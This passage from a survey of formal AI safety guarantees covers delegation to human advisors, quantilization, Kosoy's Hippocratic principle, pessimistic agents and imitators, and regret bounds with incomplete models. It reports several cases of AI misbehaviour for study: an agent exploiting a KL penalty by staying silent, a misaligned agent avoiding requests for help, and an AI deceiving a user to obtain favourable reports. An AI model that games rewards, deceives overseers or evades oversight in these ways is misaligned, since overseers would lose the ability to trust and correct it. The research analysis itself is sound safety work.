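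Both theorems require knowledge that a designer may not have. Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The agent in the 2025 paper starts with no model of its environment, but it needs a class of policies that includes the advisor's and a perfect measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones.

### Experiments with asking and stopping

The need for perfect measurement is a serious weakness, because in practice the agent would have to recognise every unfamiliar situation. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes several relevant experiments. One uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over gaps and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters move it, the trained agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, as skilfully as before.

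Czempin and colleagues (2026) let such an agent hand over control to an expert for the rest of the level. The aim was to get a high score with few requests. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple rules did best: asking whenever the agent gave no action a high probability, and asking with a small fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and gets more chances to ask. As Plaut notes, this helps only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall were a trap, many requests would come too late.

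Moving the coin only slightly changed a familiar-looking picture, but the theorem's similarity check has to catch such changes if they matter. None of the detectors met the theorem's assumption, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theorem. But it suggests the assumption is hard to meet even in a simple game.

Language models may be better at recognising risk in words. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving software tools and told them they could quit. Another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. Plaut points out that the experiment did not test a prompt that asked for caution without mentioning quitting, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder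 to be careful.

An agent that has nobody to ask for help can also abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied an agent that can either follow a policy it has already learned or abstain for a reward of 0. The policy does well in familiar situations but may do very badly in unfamiliar ones. The agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and the policy's reward changes only gradually with the situation. If the reward can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and is positive in the most familiar situation, then trying the policy at a distance of 0.1 can't lose more than 0.2. The agent first tries the policy in situations close to familiar ones, and goes further when the horizon is longer. Its regret relative to the best policy is sublinear.

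This result avoids the problem of the two buttons by giving the agent a third option that is known to be safe. It also assumes that each new situation is drawn independently of what the agent did before, so a bad action can cause a large loss but can't trap the agent. It shows that an agent can learn cautiously without help, but not that it can do without the advisor in an environment with traps.

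Another objection to relying on requests for help is that a misaligned agent would avoid making them. Plaut accepts that it probably would, but he intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch an agent that already has the wrong goals. The hope is that an agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask, because it can learn from the answer what it should do. In the theorems, the agent asks because the algorithm makes it. They don't show that training a neural network would produce the same behavior.

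### Can the advisor follow the plan?

Kosoy's assumption that the advisor never enters a trap applies in every state, including states that only the AI could have caused. In the 2018 discussion of her agenda, a commenter asked why such an advisor should exist, since judging which actions are catastrophic might require understanding much of the AI's view of the world. Kosoy agreed that the problem was real. A person may act sensibly alone but not when taking over from an AI halfway through a task, because the person can't see the AI's plan, which is part of its internal state.

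She suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. Because the AI takes only actions that the advisor might take, it would have to keep the diary too, and an advisor who took over could read what the AI was doing and why. The proposal assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects on the rest of the world.

The commenter replied with the example of an AI carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor when the advisor doesn't understand how reactors work. The AI could first write the plan in the diary, but the commenter thought this was essentially the same as making the AI transparent, which is itself a hard problem. Kosoy answered that transparency wouldn't require a separate technique, because an advisor would not build a reactor without having seen an explanation of reactors, so the AI wouldn't either.

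This is a good answer if the advisor knows when an explanation is missing. Another commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which builds a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that the advisor won't do anything weird and complicated that they don't understand, so neither will the AI. But people often use things they wrongly believe they understand, and a dangerous plan may be made up of steps that each look ordinary.

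The explanation may also be misleading. Kosoy argued that the diary gives some protection from manipulation, because the AI can write only explanations that the advisor could have produced. She conceded that this isn't enough, since the AI could include every argument for a plan that the advisor might think of and omit every argument against it. She hoped to strengthen the protection with ideas from debate, an approach in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The diary was an informal proposal, and the 2019 theorem doesn't include it.

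The same commenter asked whether delegation makes an AI any safer than having a human review all its actions. Kosoy said the current version is more or less a way to get such a review with less human effort, provided the reviewer is conservative. This version can't make the AI's judgement of traps better than the advisor's. Where testing a prediction might be fatal, the AI has to rely on what it learned from the advisor, which amounts to human judgement.

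A wrong judgement by the advisor can do more damage than a single bad action, because the agent may repeat the mistake. Suppose opening a certain valve in the reactor is useful but has a 1% chance of causing a meltdown each time. An advisor who doesn't know about the danger opens it once, and nothing happens. Every hypothesis in Kosoy's theorem includes a sane advisor, so the agent discards all the hypotheses in which opening the valve risks a permanent disaster. It may then open the valve every day, and the chance of a meltdown within 500 days is more than 99%.

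Kosoy has considered defining a sane advisor by the advisor's own beliefs instead of the true environment. The agent would then be guaranteed to do as well as possible according to those beliefs, so the advisor would consider no other strategy better than building it. This is easier to satisfy, and it may be the most that anyone can ask of a machine that learns about danger only from people. It would not prevent the meltdown, because the advisor believes that the valve is safe. Kosoy's later work instead allows for an advisor who sometimes enters traps.

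## Guarantees measured against human behaviour

An AI that learns safety from a fallible person can't be guaranteed to avoid every disaster, but it might be guaranteed to cause disasters at most a few times as often as the person would, or to leave the person no worse off than they would be without it. These guarantees compare the AI with a human, whereas a regret bound compares it with the best policy for the true environment.

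### Choosing among things a person might do

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced quantilization, Jessica Taylor's alternative to maximising expected utility. A quantilizer needs a base policy, for example a model of how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the base policy's relative probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions the base policy might take.

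Suppose a trader is equally likely to follow any of 1,000 plans, and only the most profitable one crashes the market. The trader picks that plan 0.1% of the time, while an AI that maximises profit always picks it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so its chance of causing a crash is 1%.

The general bound takes two steps. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer spreads its choices over a fraction q of the base policy's probability, so Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

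Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy, and the designer doesn't need to know the cost. No other policy with this guarantee gets more expected utility. If a policy took some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q, it would violate the bound when only that action had a cost. The best a policy can do within these limits is to give the highest-utility action as much probability as allowed, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantilizer does.

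The bound assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only be bad. If ordinary actions often have large unforeseen effects, both good and bad, these may roughly cancel out in a person's behaviour, but a quantilizer could multiply the bad ones by 1/q and lose the good ones. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that if the unforeseen effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If the losses are limited but the gains are not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee than anything in between.

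Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. The quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the flaw in all three tasks. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task for which the theory guaranteed a result.

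Repetition is a more serious problem. If a quantilizer makes two decisions separately, the expected harm from some pair of actions can be 1/q² times as high as under the base policy. With twenty decisions, the factor is 1/q²⁰, which is about a million when q = 0.5. This matters when the harm comes from the combination of actions. For example, a long series of ordinary decisions to buy or sell one share could encode a dangerous program that another computer records and runs.

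If the costs of separate decisions simply add up, the factor stays at 1/q. Kosoy makes an assumption of this kind in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilization to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Computing a quantilizing policy is then not fundamentally harder than computing an optimal one, but the assumption excludes the trading example.

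### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021 Kosoy proposed what she called the Hippocratic principle, which requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation according to the user's beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. She argued that a user who could either run such an AI or keep thinking about other designs loses nothing by running it.

The formal version compares two outcomes in each world the AI thinks possible, one with the AI in control and one with the user in control. The shortfall is how much worse the outcome is with the AI in control, by the user's own assessment, or zero if it is better. The average shortfall over all these worlds must be at most a small number ε, whenever we measure the outcome. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the AI would do 0.3 better than the user in one and 0.1 worse in the other. The AI does better on average, but its average shortfall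 is 0.05, so it violates the principle for ε = 0.01.

An AI that always lets the user act meets the requirement trivially. Kosoy therefore described a protocol that can improve on the user, and Byrnes explains it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. The user and the AI share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either types or lets the user type. The user regularly reports a timeline, meaning the probability of succeeding or failing at the task within the next hour, day or month without further help. The AI learns by watching what the user tends to do and how the reports change afterwards.

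The AI can't just aim for the most optimistic report, because it might get one by deceiving the user. Kosoy counts a corrupted report as a failure, so if the user correctly estimates a 1% chance of failing within the next hour, the user's own behaviour leads to deception or any other disaster at most 1% of the time. The AI draws five plans for the hour from its model of the user and carries out the one it expects to lead to the best report. Even if it mistakes every disaster for a success, it can cause one only if a disastrous plan is among the five, which has a probability of at most 5%.

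An AI with a 5% risk of disaster per hour is not safe enough to take over repeatedly without further checks. Over 40 independent hours, its chance of causing a disaster is 87%, against 33% for a user with a 1% hourly risk. So the AI takes over for an hour only if it can show that the expected gain is worth the added risk.

Let p be the user's chance of eventual success without more help. If the hour carries a 5% risk of disaster, the AI must expect p to rise to at least p/0.95 if no disaster occurs. A 10% chance must rise to about 10.5%, and a 90% chance to 94.7%. If p is already above 95%, no plan can meet this requirement, and the AI has to delegate. To take over for 40 hours in a row at this hourly risk, the AI would have to raise p almost eightfold, which is possible if p starts at 10% but not if it starts at 20%.

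Working in short stretches also makes the user's reports more reliable. Suppose that over a whole project the user has a 2% chance of real success and a 10% chance of being deceived into reporting success. About five times in six, an AI that selected projects by their final report would choose one in which the user had been deceived. People who expect to eventually fail at a hard task usually don't expect to fail in the next hour, so a favourable report after one hour is much better evidence.

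One critic worried that the AI could still steer towards a distant goal of its own through a series of harmless-looking steps. Kosoy answered that the AI chooses each step for the user's assessment at the end of that step, not for where it might lead. This relies heavily on the user's estimates. If the true risk is 10% an hour when the user believes it is 1%, the best of five plans could be disastrous 41% of the time. The AI's predictions must also be accurate to within a known margin, and Byrnes doubts anyone can achieve that safely.

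Kosoy regarded short-term quantilization as proof that the principle is achievable, and thought better strategies might exist. By 2023 she had moved on to a different protocol, Physicalist Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this hypothetical design, which is meant to learn the user's values and act on them.

### Pessimism about the unknown

Michael Cohen and his co-authors also compare an AI with a human, but they get safety from how the AI handles uncertainty. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that takes its most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses.

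Suppose the agent's hypotheses have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and β is 0.95. The agent considers the first three. An untried action would yield 0.9 under the first two and 0.1 under the third, while a familiar action yields 0.6 under all three. The untried action is better on average, but the agent prefers the familiar one because its worst case is 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the untried action.

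Such an agent would rarely explore, so it has an advisor. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the advisor at random from its current beliefs. If, under these hypotheses, the advisor would do sufficiently better than the agent would in its worst case, the agent lets the advisor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the advisor's and that its probability of asking goes to zero.

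Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. For any event in a chosen complexity class, the designer can choose the set of hypotheses and β so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, either the advisor causes the event before the agent does or it never happens. The designer doesn't have to know how to describe the event. Roughly, this works because the agent can't rule out a hypothesis that matches the real world until the event occurs but predicts no reward afterwards. If the event is simple to describe, so is this hypothesis, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will take it into account.

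The theorem assumes that the true environment and the advisor's policy are both among the agent's hypotheses. In general, nobody could compute the agent's beliefs. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough never to cause an unprecedented accident may also never make a similarly unprecedented discovery.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar idea to imitation. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the advisor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another assigns them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.2, and queries the advisor with the remaining probability of 0.3.

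If the set of models includes the true one, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking for help than the advisor is to take it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event would be unlikely with the advisor in control, its probability is also limited with the imitator in control, even without resets. Requests for help become rarer, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum, but there can still be many of them. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), for example, there would be about 6,600 requests in the first million steps, and the total would grow without limit.

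### When the base policy is itself learned

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but asks where trusted distributions come from. In practice, the base policy is a model trained to imitate people. For example, when developers penalise a language model for diverging from a reference policy, that reference is often a model trained to predict human text.

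The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, the average of ln(π/β), where π and β are the probabilities that the new and base policies give to what the new policy does. This is measured in nats. A budget of 10 nats lets the new policy always do something that the base policy would do about once in 22,000 times. A quantilizer's divergence from its base policy is ln(1/q), so 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1/22,000.

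Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how such guarantees can fail. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but an imitator trained on limited data gives pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always presses the button has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. A quantilizer based on the imitator has the same problem. With q = 0.01, it might press the button 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as the imitator.

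The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator whose prior favours short programs. It shows that after any event that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible utility while staying close to the imitator. Its divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the utility function, the event and one further number used in finding the policy.

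The proof takes any model of the person and adds an instruction to switch to maximising utility when a particular event occurs. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the modified model starts out about a millionth as probable as the original. As in Christiano's simulation scenario, earlier data can't change that ratio, because the two models make the same predictions until the event. The imitator must therefore give the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, and a policy can exploit this while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats over its whole lifetime.

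More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An experiment tested for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. The agent got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in a short text. With a budget of 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred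 the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations with real teachers would look like this. If so, the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the imitator, as the argument predicts. The experiment doesn't test the whole argument, because the silent policy was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The result was also harmless, and the theorem is about a far more capable imitator.

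The proposed remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator as the base policy. As long as the imitator's set of models includes the true one, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person does, so a policy that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of the person. When no policy can stay that close, the AI must ask for help. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. An ensemble of models might approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

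### The price in capability

The inequality that limits a quantilizer's disasters also limits its successes. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for some disease in one attempt, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-million chance. Carey's *When to use quantilization* suggests using quantilizers for tasks where doing better than a person by some small factor is enough, but that may not be enough for several important problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation is not a cost-effective safety measure, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless.

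An AI can recover some of the lost ability by choosing repeatedly. If it picks the best of five plans in each of 40 hours, it can follow a course that the user had only about a one in 10²⁸ chance of following. Kosoy's protocol can therefore do much better than its user, but for the same reason its risk needs checking every hour. She expected such an AI to play chess substantially better than the person it was helping, but not as well as one that simply tried to win. She conceded that it might therefore be unable to compete with an unconstrained, unaligned AI, though it might still be good enough.

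## Guarantees when the true world is not among the hypotheses

Kosoy's theorem on delegation and Cohen and Hutter's on pessimism both assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. It is almost certainly false for an agent in the real world.

To plan with a hypothesis, an agent has to simulate what would happen if the hypothesis were true, which must take less computation than the agent has. The world contains the agent, other machines and people, so no hypothesis the agent can simulate describes the world exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025) add in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world as a Markov decision process would have an astronomical number of states.

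Other learners make the problem worse. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that a strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural, general class that does contain such strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution in which agents consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about agents that use the same device. But many reflective oracles are possible, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as if somebody had coordinated their designs.

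### How a standard bound fails

Dividing a Bayesian regret bound by the true environment's prior probability gives nothing useful here, because that probability is zero.

The agent may also do badly in practice. Suppose the lamp machine's owner can predict the Bayes-optimal agent's choices and rewires the machine before every press, so that the button the agent is about to press gives red nine times in ten. Neither of the agent's hypotheses allows for this. Typically the agent presses A, sees red and decides that B is better, then presses B, sees red and returns to even odds between its hypotheses. It sees green on only 10% of presses, however long it runs. Choosing buttons by tossing a coin would give green half the time, because the owner couldn't predict the coin.

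In an environment with traps, the failure can be permanent. Kosoy's delegating agent takes an action only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. This rule protects the agent only if one of those hypotheses is true.

### Paying for the distance to the truth

An agnostic guarantee doesn't assume that the hypothesis class contains the truth. One common form is

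regret ≤ a√T + bεT,

where ε is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis, and a and b don't depend on T. If a = b = 1 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 100 after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds the first is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. The bound on average regret never falls below 0.01 per round, however much the agent learns. This may be acceptable if each loss is small and separate. It is not enough when mistakes are irreversible, since Plaut and colleagues showed that total regret must then approach zero.

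Appel and Kosoy object that ε typically measures the error in the worst state, whereas realistic models are accurate in some regions and useless in others. Suppose a driver's map is perfect except that it shows one bridge that has collapsed. The error at the bridge is as large as possible, so the bound is useless even if the driver never needs to cross the bridge.

Other agnostic bounds compare the agent with the best policy in hindsight, as Exp3's bound does with the best single arm. This standard is very hard to meet in reinforcement learning if an adversary can choose how the environment responds to each action. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) cites a result that the best achievable regret is then of the order of √((SA)^H · T), for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes. With ten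 states, two actions and ten steps, bringing the average regret down to a tenth of the largest possible reward takes about 10 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's own algorithm needs about 40,000 episodes if the adversary controls only one step of each episode and the agent knows which step.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy's alternative is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of an endless sequence of bits, numbered from 0, in which every odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it. Even if the even-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the forecaster to simulate, the rule about odd bits is still exactly true, and a good forecaster should learn it. An incomplete model is the set of all environments that obey such a rule.

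The essay *a simple explanation of incomplete models* shows why filling the gap with a 50:50 guess for each even bit fails. In its example, friends predict a magician's coin flips. Suppose Joe knows that odd flips come up heads 60% of the time, and Carl knows that even flips always come up heads. Each guesses 50:50 on the flips he knows nothing about. On every even flip, Bayesian updating doubles Carl's odds relative to Joe's, while Joe gains only about 2% on a typical odd flip. After ten flips of each kind, the odds are typically more than 800 to 1 for Carl. The combined forecast is then almost the same as Carl's, so it gives odd flips about a 50% chance of heads when the true chance is 60%. Pairing up the friends, with one for odd flips and one for even, would solve this, but it turns ten hypotheses into 100 pairs, and three kinds of flip would require 1,000 combinations.

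Kosoy proved that a forecaster can learn incomplete models directly. The forecaster sets prices in an imaginary betting market, and each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the prices contradict it. The forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers can't profit as a group, so no gambler can win an unlimited amount. If a model on the forecaster's list is true, the forecasts therefore come to agree with it. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the forecaster takes no actions.

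### Regret against an incomplete model

In 2018 Kosoy extended the idea to agents that act. Let Φ be an incomplete model, and let E[U | π, μ] be the expected discounted utility of policy π in environment μ. A class of incomplete models is learnable if there are policies π*, one for each discount factor γ, such that for every Φ in the class

max_π min_{μ∈Φ} E[U | π, μ] − min_{μ∈Φ} E[U | π*, μ] → 0 as γ → 1.

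The first term is the most that someone who knew Φ, but not which of its environments was the true one, could guarantee in expectation. The second is what the learner gets in the environment in Φ that is worst for it. If each Φ contains only one environment, the difference is ordinary regret.

Suppose arm A always pays 0.6, and arm B pays between 0.3 and 0.9. Theorists use "nature" to mean whatever determines the unspecified details, and here nature sets B's payment separately each round. B guarantees only 0.3, so the most an agent can guarantee itself is 0.6 per round. An agent that always chooses A has zero regret in the new sense. But if B pays 0.9 every time, that agent earns 0.3 less per round than it would by always choosing B, or 300 less over 1,000 rounds.

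We can avoid that loss in a case this small. Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms, an adversarial bandit algorithm such as Exp3 already gives the guarantee for incomplete models. With two arms and 1,000 rounds, Exp3's expected regret is at most about 53, so its expected total reward is at least 847 if B always pays 0.9, and at least 547 if B always pays 0.3. The new kind of regret is useful when there are infinitely many arms or when an agent has to plan, because it may then be impossible to match a stronger benchmark.

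A richer hypothesis class also reduces the loss. Appel and Kosoy observe that several incomplete models can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret for all of them must do about as well as the best guarantee among the true ones. Suppose we add the model "B always pays at least 0.8". The agent can choose B until it pays less than 0.8, then choose A forever. If the new model is true, the agent gets at least 0.8 every round. If it is false, the agent loses at most 0.3 in total compared with always choosing A. An agent that never tries B would now have regret 0.2 per round under the new model.

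### Results for bandits and episodes

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved the first regret bound of this kind for a large class of bandit problems. Each arm has a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, and nature may pick any distribution from it in each round. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant but unknown, while the split between them varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. Regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the constraints on the outcomes have a suitable linear form. Kosoy describes the weaker notion of regret as the tradeoff for making weaker assumptions.

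Appel and Kosoy improved the bound for these linear problems and extended the approach to episodic reinforcement learning. Their agent sees which of S states it is in, and its actions determine a set of possible next states and rewards. Nature may choose from this set in a way that depends on everything that has happened, including in earlier episodes. The regret over T episodes is of the order of

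H√(S³AT),

up to logarithmic factors, if the value that can be secured in one episode is at most 1. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, about 20 million episodes bring the average regret down to 0.1, again ignoring constants. This is far fewer than the 10 trillion needed to compete with the best policy in hindsight, because the agent has to match only what it could have secured. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar rate.

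Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case of the bandit problem. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and the hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps a record of the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found possible. It chooses the arm that looks best under the worst possible outcome, with a penalty for outcomes that don't fit the record. The record starts out too small, so the learner is optimistic. It plays the same arm until the average outcome clearly departs from the record, then expands the record and chooses again. Over T rounds, the record expands only about log T times, and the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to √T.

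They also showed that small changes make the problem NP-hard, so it is believed to have no efficient algorithm. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. Choosing the best arm is then hard even when the hypothesis is known. In another example, choosing the arm is easy but learning is still hard. These results concern the worst cases, so they don't rule out fast algorithms for problems with more structure, but nobody has yet identified a structure that would cover a general agent.

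Two other papers address related problems. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) proves sublinear bounds on an agent's regret and its violations of safety constraints when an adversary helps determine the next state. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent that learns with incomplete models in the way Kosoy's theory prescribes. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents, but it handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no states, so its actions can't change the situation it faces next.

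A general agent would have to act in a single run, with lasting consequences, in a world it can only partly observe. The 2025 theorem for reinforcement learning assumes a small set of observable states and a reset after every episode. Kosoy suggested in 2018 that a finite model could represent an infinite world if we divide the world's states into cells and let nature choose the exact state within each cell. This makes a finite model more plausible, but the theorem still requires episodes.

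### When the guarantee is empty

An incomplete model is easier to satisfy than a complete one, but there is still no guarantee if every model in the class is false. A designer can make a model more likely to be true by allowing more environments, but this lowers the value that the agent can secure. If the designer isn't sure that arm A always gives a reward of 0.6 and allows anything from 0.5 to 0.7, that value falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If both arms may give anything from 0 to 1, it falls to 0, and every policy has zero regret.

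The same thing can happen in a realistic problem. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possibilities. If that set includes people who wreck everything whatever the robot does, the robot can't guarantee a good outcome, and the theorem holds even if it does nothing useful. The designer has to exclude such behaviour or treat it as improbable. Aryal and colleagues describe how an agent can assign ordinary probabilities to incomplete models and average their worst cases. A model in which every policy ends in disaster then lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the agent chooses according to the other models.

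Traps can make the guarantee nearly worthless even when the model is true. If one incomplete model covers both possible versions of the machine with one fatal button, an agent can guarantee at most half of the available reward on average, by tossing a coin to choose the button. This agent has zero regret but presses the fatal button half the time. To do better, it still needs an advisor or some other source of knowledge about which button is safe.

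## Whether a formal definition captures the informal requirement

The agent that tosses a coin to choose between two buttons has zero regret against its incomplete model, yet it presses the fatal button half the time. The theorem about this agent is correct, but this kind of regret doesn't match what most people mean by acting well. A proof can't reveal this mismatch, because it takes its definitions as given.

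Researchers therefore have to judge definitions in other ways. A good definition should give the right answer in clear cases and be too simple to have been tailored to them. It helps if people who started from different ideas arrived at equivalent definitions. The definition should also survive serious attempts to find a counterexample, either a harmful system that meets it or a good system that doesn't.

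### Intuition as evidence

In 2018 Kosoy described a "quasiscientific" way to test answers to philosophical questions. Scientists prefer simple theories that fit the data. Where nobody agrees on what the data would be, she prefers simple theories that fit intuition in cases where it seems reliable because the situation is simple, familiar or much thought about. To test a theory further, we apply it to a new situation and see whether its answer becomes intuitive after enough reflection.

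Kosoy's measure of agency gives a higher score to behaviour that takes many bits to describe but serves a goal that takes few. A reader pointed out that it can give a low score to a program that is close to an ideal agent. For example, a short program can search by brute force for the best action under a 10,000-bit utility function. With the function included, the program might be only a few hundred bits longer than the function alone, so its score is at most a few hundred. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regarded this version as a toy model. A realistic version would also count running time, which is enormous for brute-force search.

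Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, object to a similar view of mathematics, on which intuitions justify axioms as observations justify scientific theories. They argue that science is decisively different because scientists agree on the data they want to explain. In *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, Clarke-Doane (2022) traces the problem of justifying mathematical beliefs to disagreements over axioms that come down to disagreements over intuitions. Kosoy concedes that agreement is harder to reach because intuitions vary between people.

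Agreement on clear cases is still very useful for testing a definition. Her definition of a trap counts only losses that remain in the limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose a disaster kills 99% of humanity, and the survivors rebuild everything within a thousand years. In that limit, any finite period carries a vanishing share of the weight, so if utility is a discounted sum of rewards that fully recover, the disaster is not a trap. A commenter on the 2018 agenda called such an outcome unacceptable, and few people would disagree. Her less precise definition for a fixed γ can count the disaster as a trap, but only if γ is small enough for a thousand years to matter.

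Intuition is less helpful in situations unlike any people have experienced, such as living alongside a far more capable AI. Someone who works with a theory for years may also come to find its answers intuitive simply through habit.

### Computability, security and fairness

Computability is the most encouraging precedent. In the early twentieth century, logicians wanted to define which functions a person could compute by following rules. The primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using only loops whose length is fixed in advance, include nearly every function in ordinary use. But suppose we list the ones that take a single number as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, with rules for computing each, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A person can compute g(n) by looking up the rules for fₙ, applying them to n and adding 1, but g differs from every function on the list, so it is not primitive recursive.

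In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed a definition of computable functions based on a formal language. Alan Turing separately analysed what a person can compute with pencil and paper, given that people can distinguish only finitely many symbols and states of mind, and based a simple machine on that analysis. He then proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. Church's student Stephen Kleene had tried to refute Church's definition with the trick that produced g. He became a supporter overnight when he realised that the trick couldn't work, because it would need a list that leaves out the programs that run forever, and no program can identify all of those. Kurt Gödel doubted Church's definition but accepted Turing's, largely because of Turing's analysis of how people compute by hand.

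Cryptographers had to revise their definitions more than once. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined encryption as secure if someone who sees an encrypted message learns nothing useful about its contents. Some schemes that meet this definition let an attacker alter a message without reading it. In a sealed auction, the attacker could turn a rival's encrypted bid of 100 into an encrypted bid of 200. Theorists responded with a stronger definition, which requires encryption to stay secure even if the attacker can have any message decrypted except the target. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that the stronger definition mattered in practice by using servers' responses to about a million altered messages to decode web traffic.

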